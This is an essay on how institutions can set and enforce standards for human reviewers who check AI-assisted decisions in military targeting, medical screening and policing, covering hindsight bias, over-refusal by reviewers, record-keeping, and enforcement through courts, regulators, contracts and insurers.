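Once reviewers know that a strike killed a family, every warning sign looks obvious. An investigator can reduce this hindsight effect by mixing the officer's file, as it stood before the strike, with ordinary cases and giving them to ten competent officers who don't know the outcome. If eight of them approve the strike, she was probably not careless, although the army may have given all of them too little information. This test only works if the system saved what was on her screen.

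Fear of blame may also make reviewers refuse too much. An officer who refuses every target will not kill civilians by mistake, but soldiers on her own side may die because a real command post survived. A radiologist who recalls every patient will miss few tumours but put hundreds of healthy people through needless tests. Institutions can discourage this by asking for the same record for approvals and refusals, and by auditing both. Protection from penalties should cover reasoned refusals that turn out to be wrong, but it need not cover reviewers who refuse at random. Those reviewers should be retrained or moved to other work.

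### Records that no court sees

An army can keep excellent records and show them to nobody. Inspectors with security clearance could examine samples, and a legislature could demand yearly totals of target nominations, refusals, wrong strikes and suspensions. An enemy would learn very little from these totals. A claims commission could read the file in private and tell victims' relatives whether the army had taken the required steps. If the records were missing, the commission could presume that the army had not taken them.

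All of this requires a government that allows independent review. Where the government refuses, the standard can still help a colonel who wants to know why his officers keep bombing the wrong houses, but it will do nothing for the families whose houses were bombed, even with a better list of duties.

### When the machine is nearly always right

Suppose the software is wrong in only five of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches three of the five errors but reverses 2% of the correct outputs will override the software 23 times and be mistaken in 20 of them. Overriding the software would then look careless, and in most cases it would be careless.

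Now suppose she refuses only when she finds outside evidence that the machine is wrong. She might catch two of the errors and wrongly reverse one correct output, so two of her three refusals are right. The machine's high accuracy is therefore a reason to expect reviewers to have better grounds for refusing, but not a reason to punish them for it. That accuracy is also an average, and may be much lower where cousins share phones.

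In some fields it will eventually make sense to stop reviewing every case and have people work on tests, audits and appeals instead, with the institution liable for what the system does. Where reviewers stay as a safeguard, their skills need to be maintained. Bauer observes that people's ability to override a system decays precisely when the system is good. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well reviewers decide without the system.

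### Who could set and enforce it

Courts could apply much of this standard under existing rules on reasonable care and feasible precautions. They could ask for the records and count any missing record against the institution that should have kept it. But courts act only when somebody sues, and they seldom act in war.

In medicine, professional bodies are well placed to set the details, because courts already listen to them. A college of radiologists could say how many scans a doctor can properly read in an hour with AI, and which ones need a second reader. Readers in Britain's breast-screening programme already test themselves on scans with known answers, so adding scans the software gets wrong would be a small change. Doctors would be writing the standard they have to meet, but a judge can still reject one that makes no sense.

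In policing, magistrates and prosecutors could do the most with the least effort. A magistrate could ask every detective who wants a warrant whether software led to the suspect and what else connects that person to the crime. A prosecutor could refuse cases in which the detective has no good answer. Legislators could extend rules like Detroit's to a whole state and have inspectors check that detectives follow them.

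European regulators will have more power once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. Bauer reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company could not take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot in practice overturn its output.

Armies would have to write the standard into doctrine, set minimum checks for each kind of target, and use inspectors from outside the chain of command. Additional Protocol I already requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, though a government may argue that targeting software is not a weapon. The Senate committee's list would supply some of the records. Allies could also refuse to act on each other's target nominations without seeing the test results.

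Buyers can act sooner than any of these. A group of hospitals or police forces can refuse to buy software unless the maker discloses its error rates, gives access to the logs and warns of updates. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a stake in the subject, argues that until late 2027 contracts are the main way to settle whether human backup in Europe is real. A provider that sells expert checking could promise to pay if the checking fails. If a failure would cost the buyer $1 million and the buyer could prove only half of them, the promised sum would have to be $2 million to cover the average loss. English courts will not enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human skill as such an interest. His analysis is a mathematical model, not a study of actual contracts.

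Insurers see claims from many institutions, and they could charge less to hospitals and police forces whose reviewers catch planted errors. Some American police forces have already changed their training or rules to keep their insurance. But insurers can refuse to cover a risk they can't price, and Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI appeared in January 2026. Armies don't normally insure their strikes, so no insurer will check how long an officer had to examine a target.
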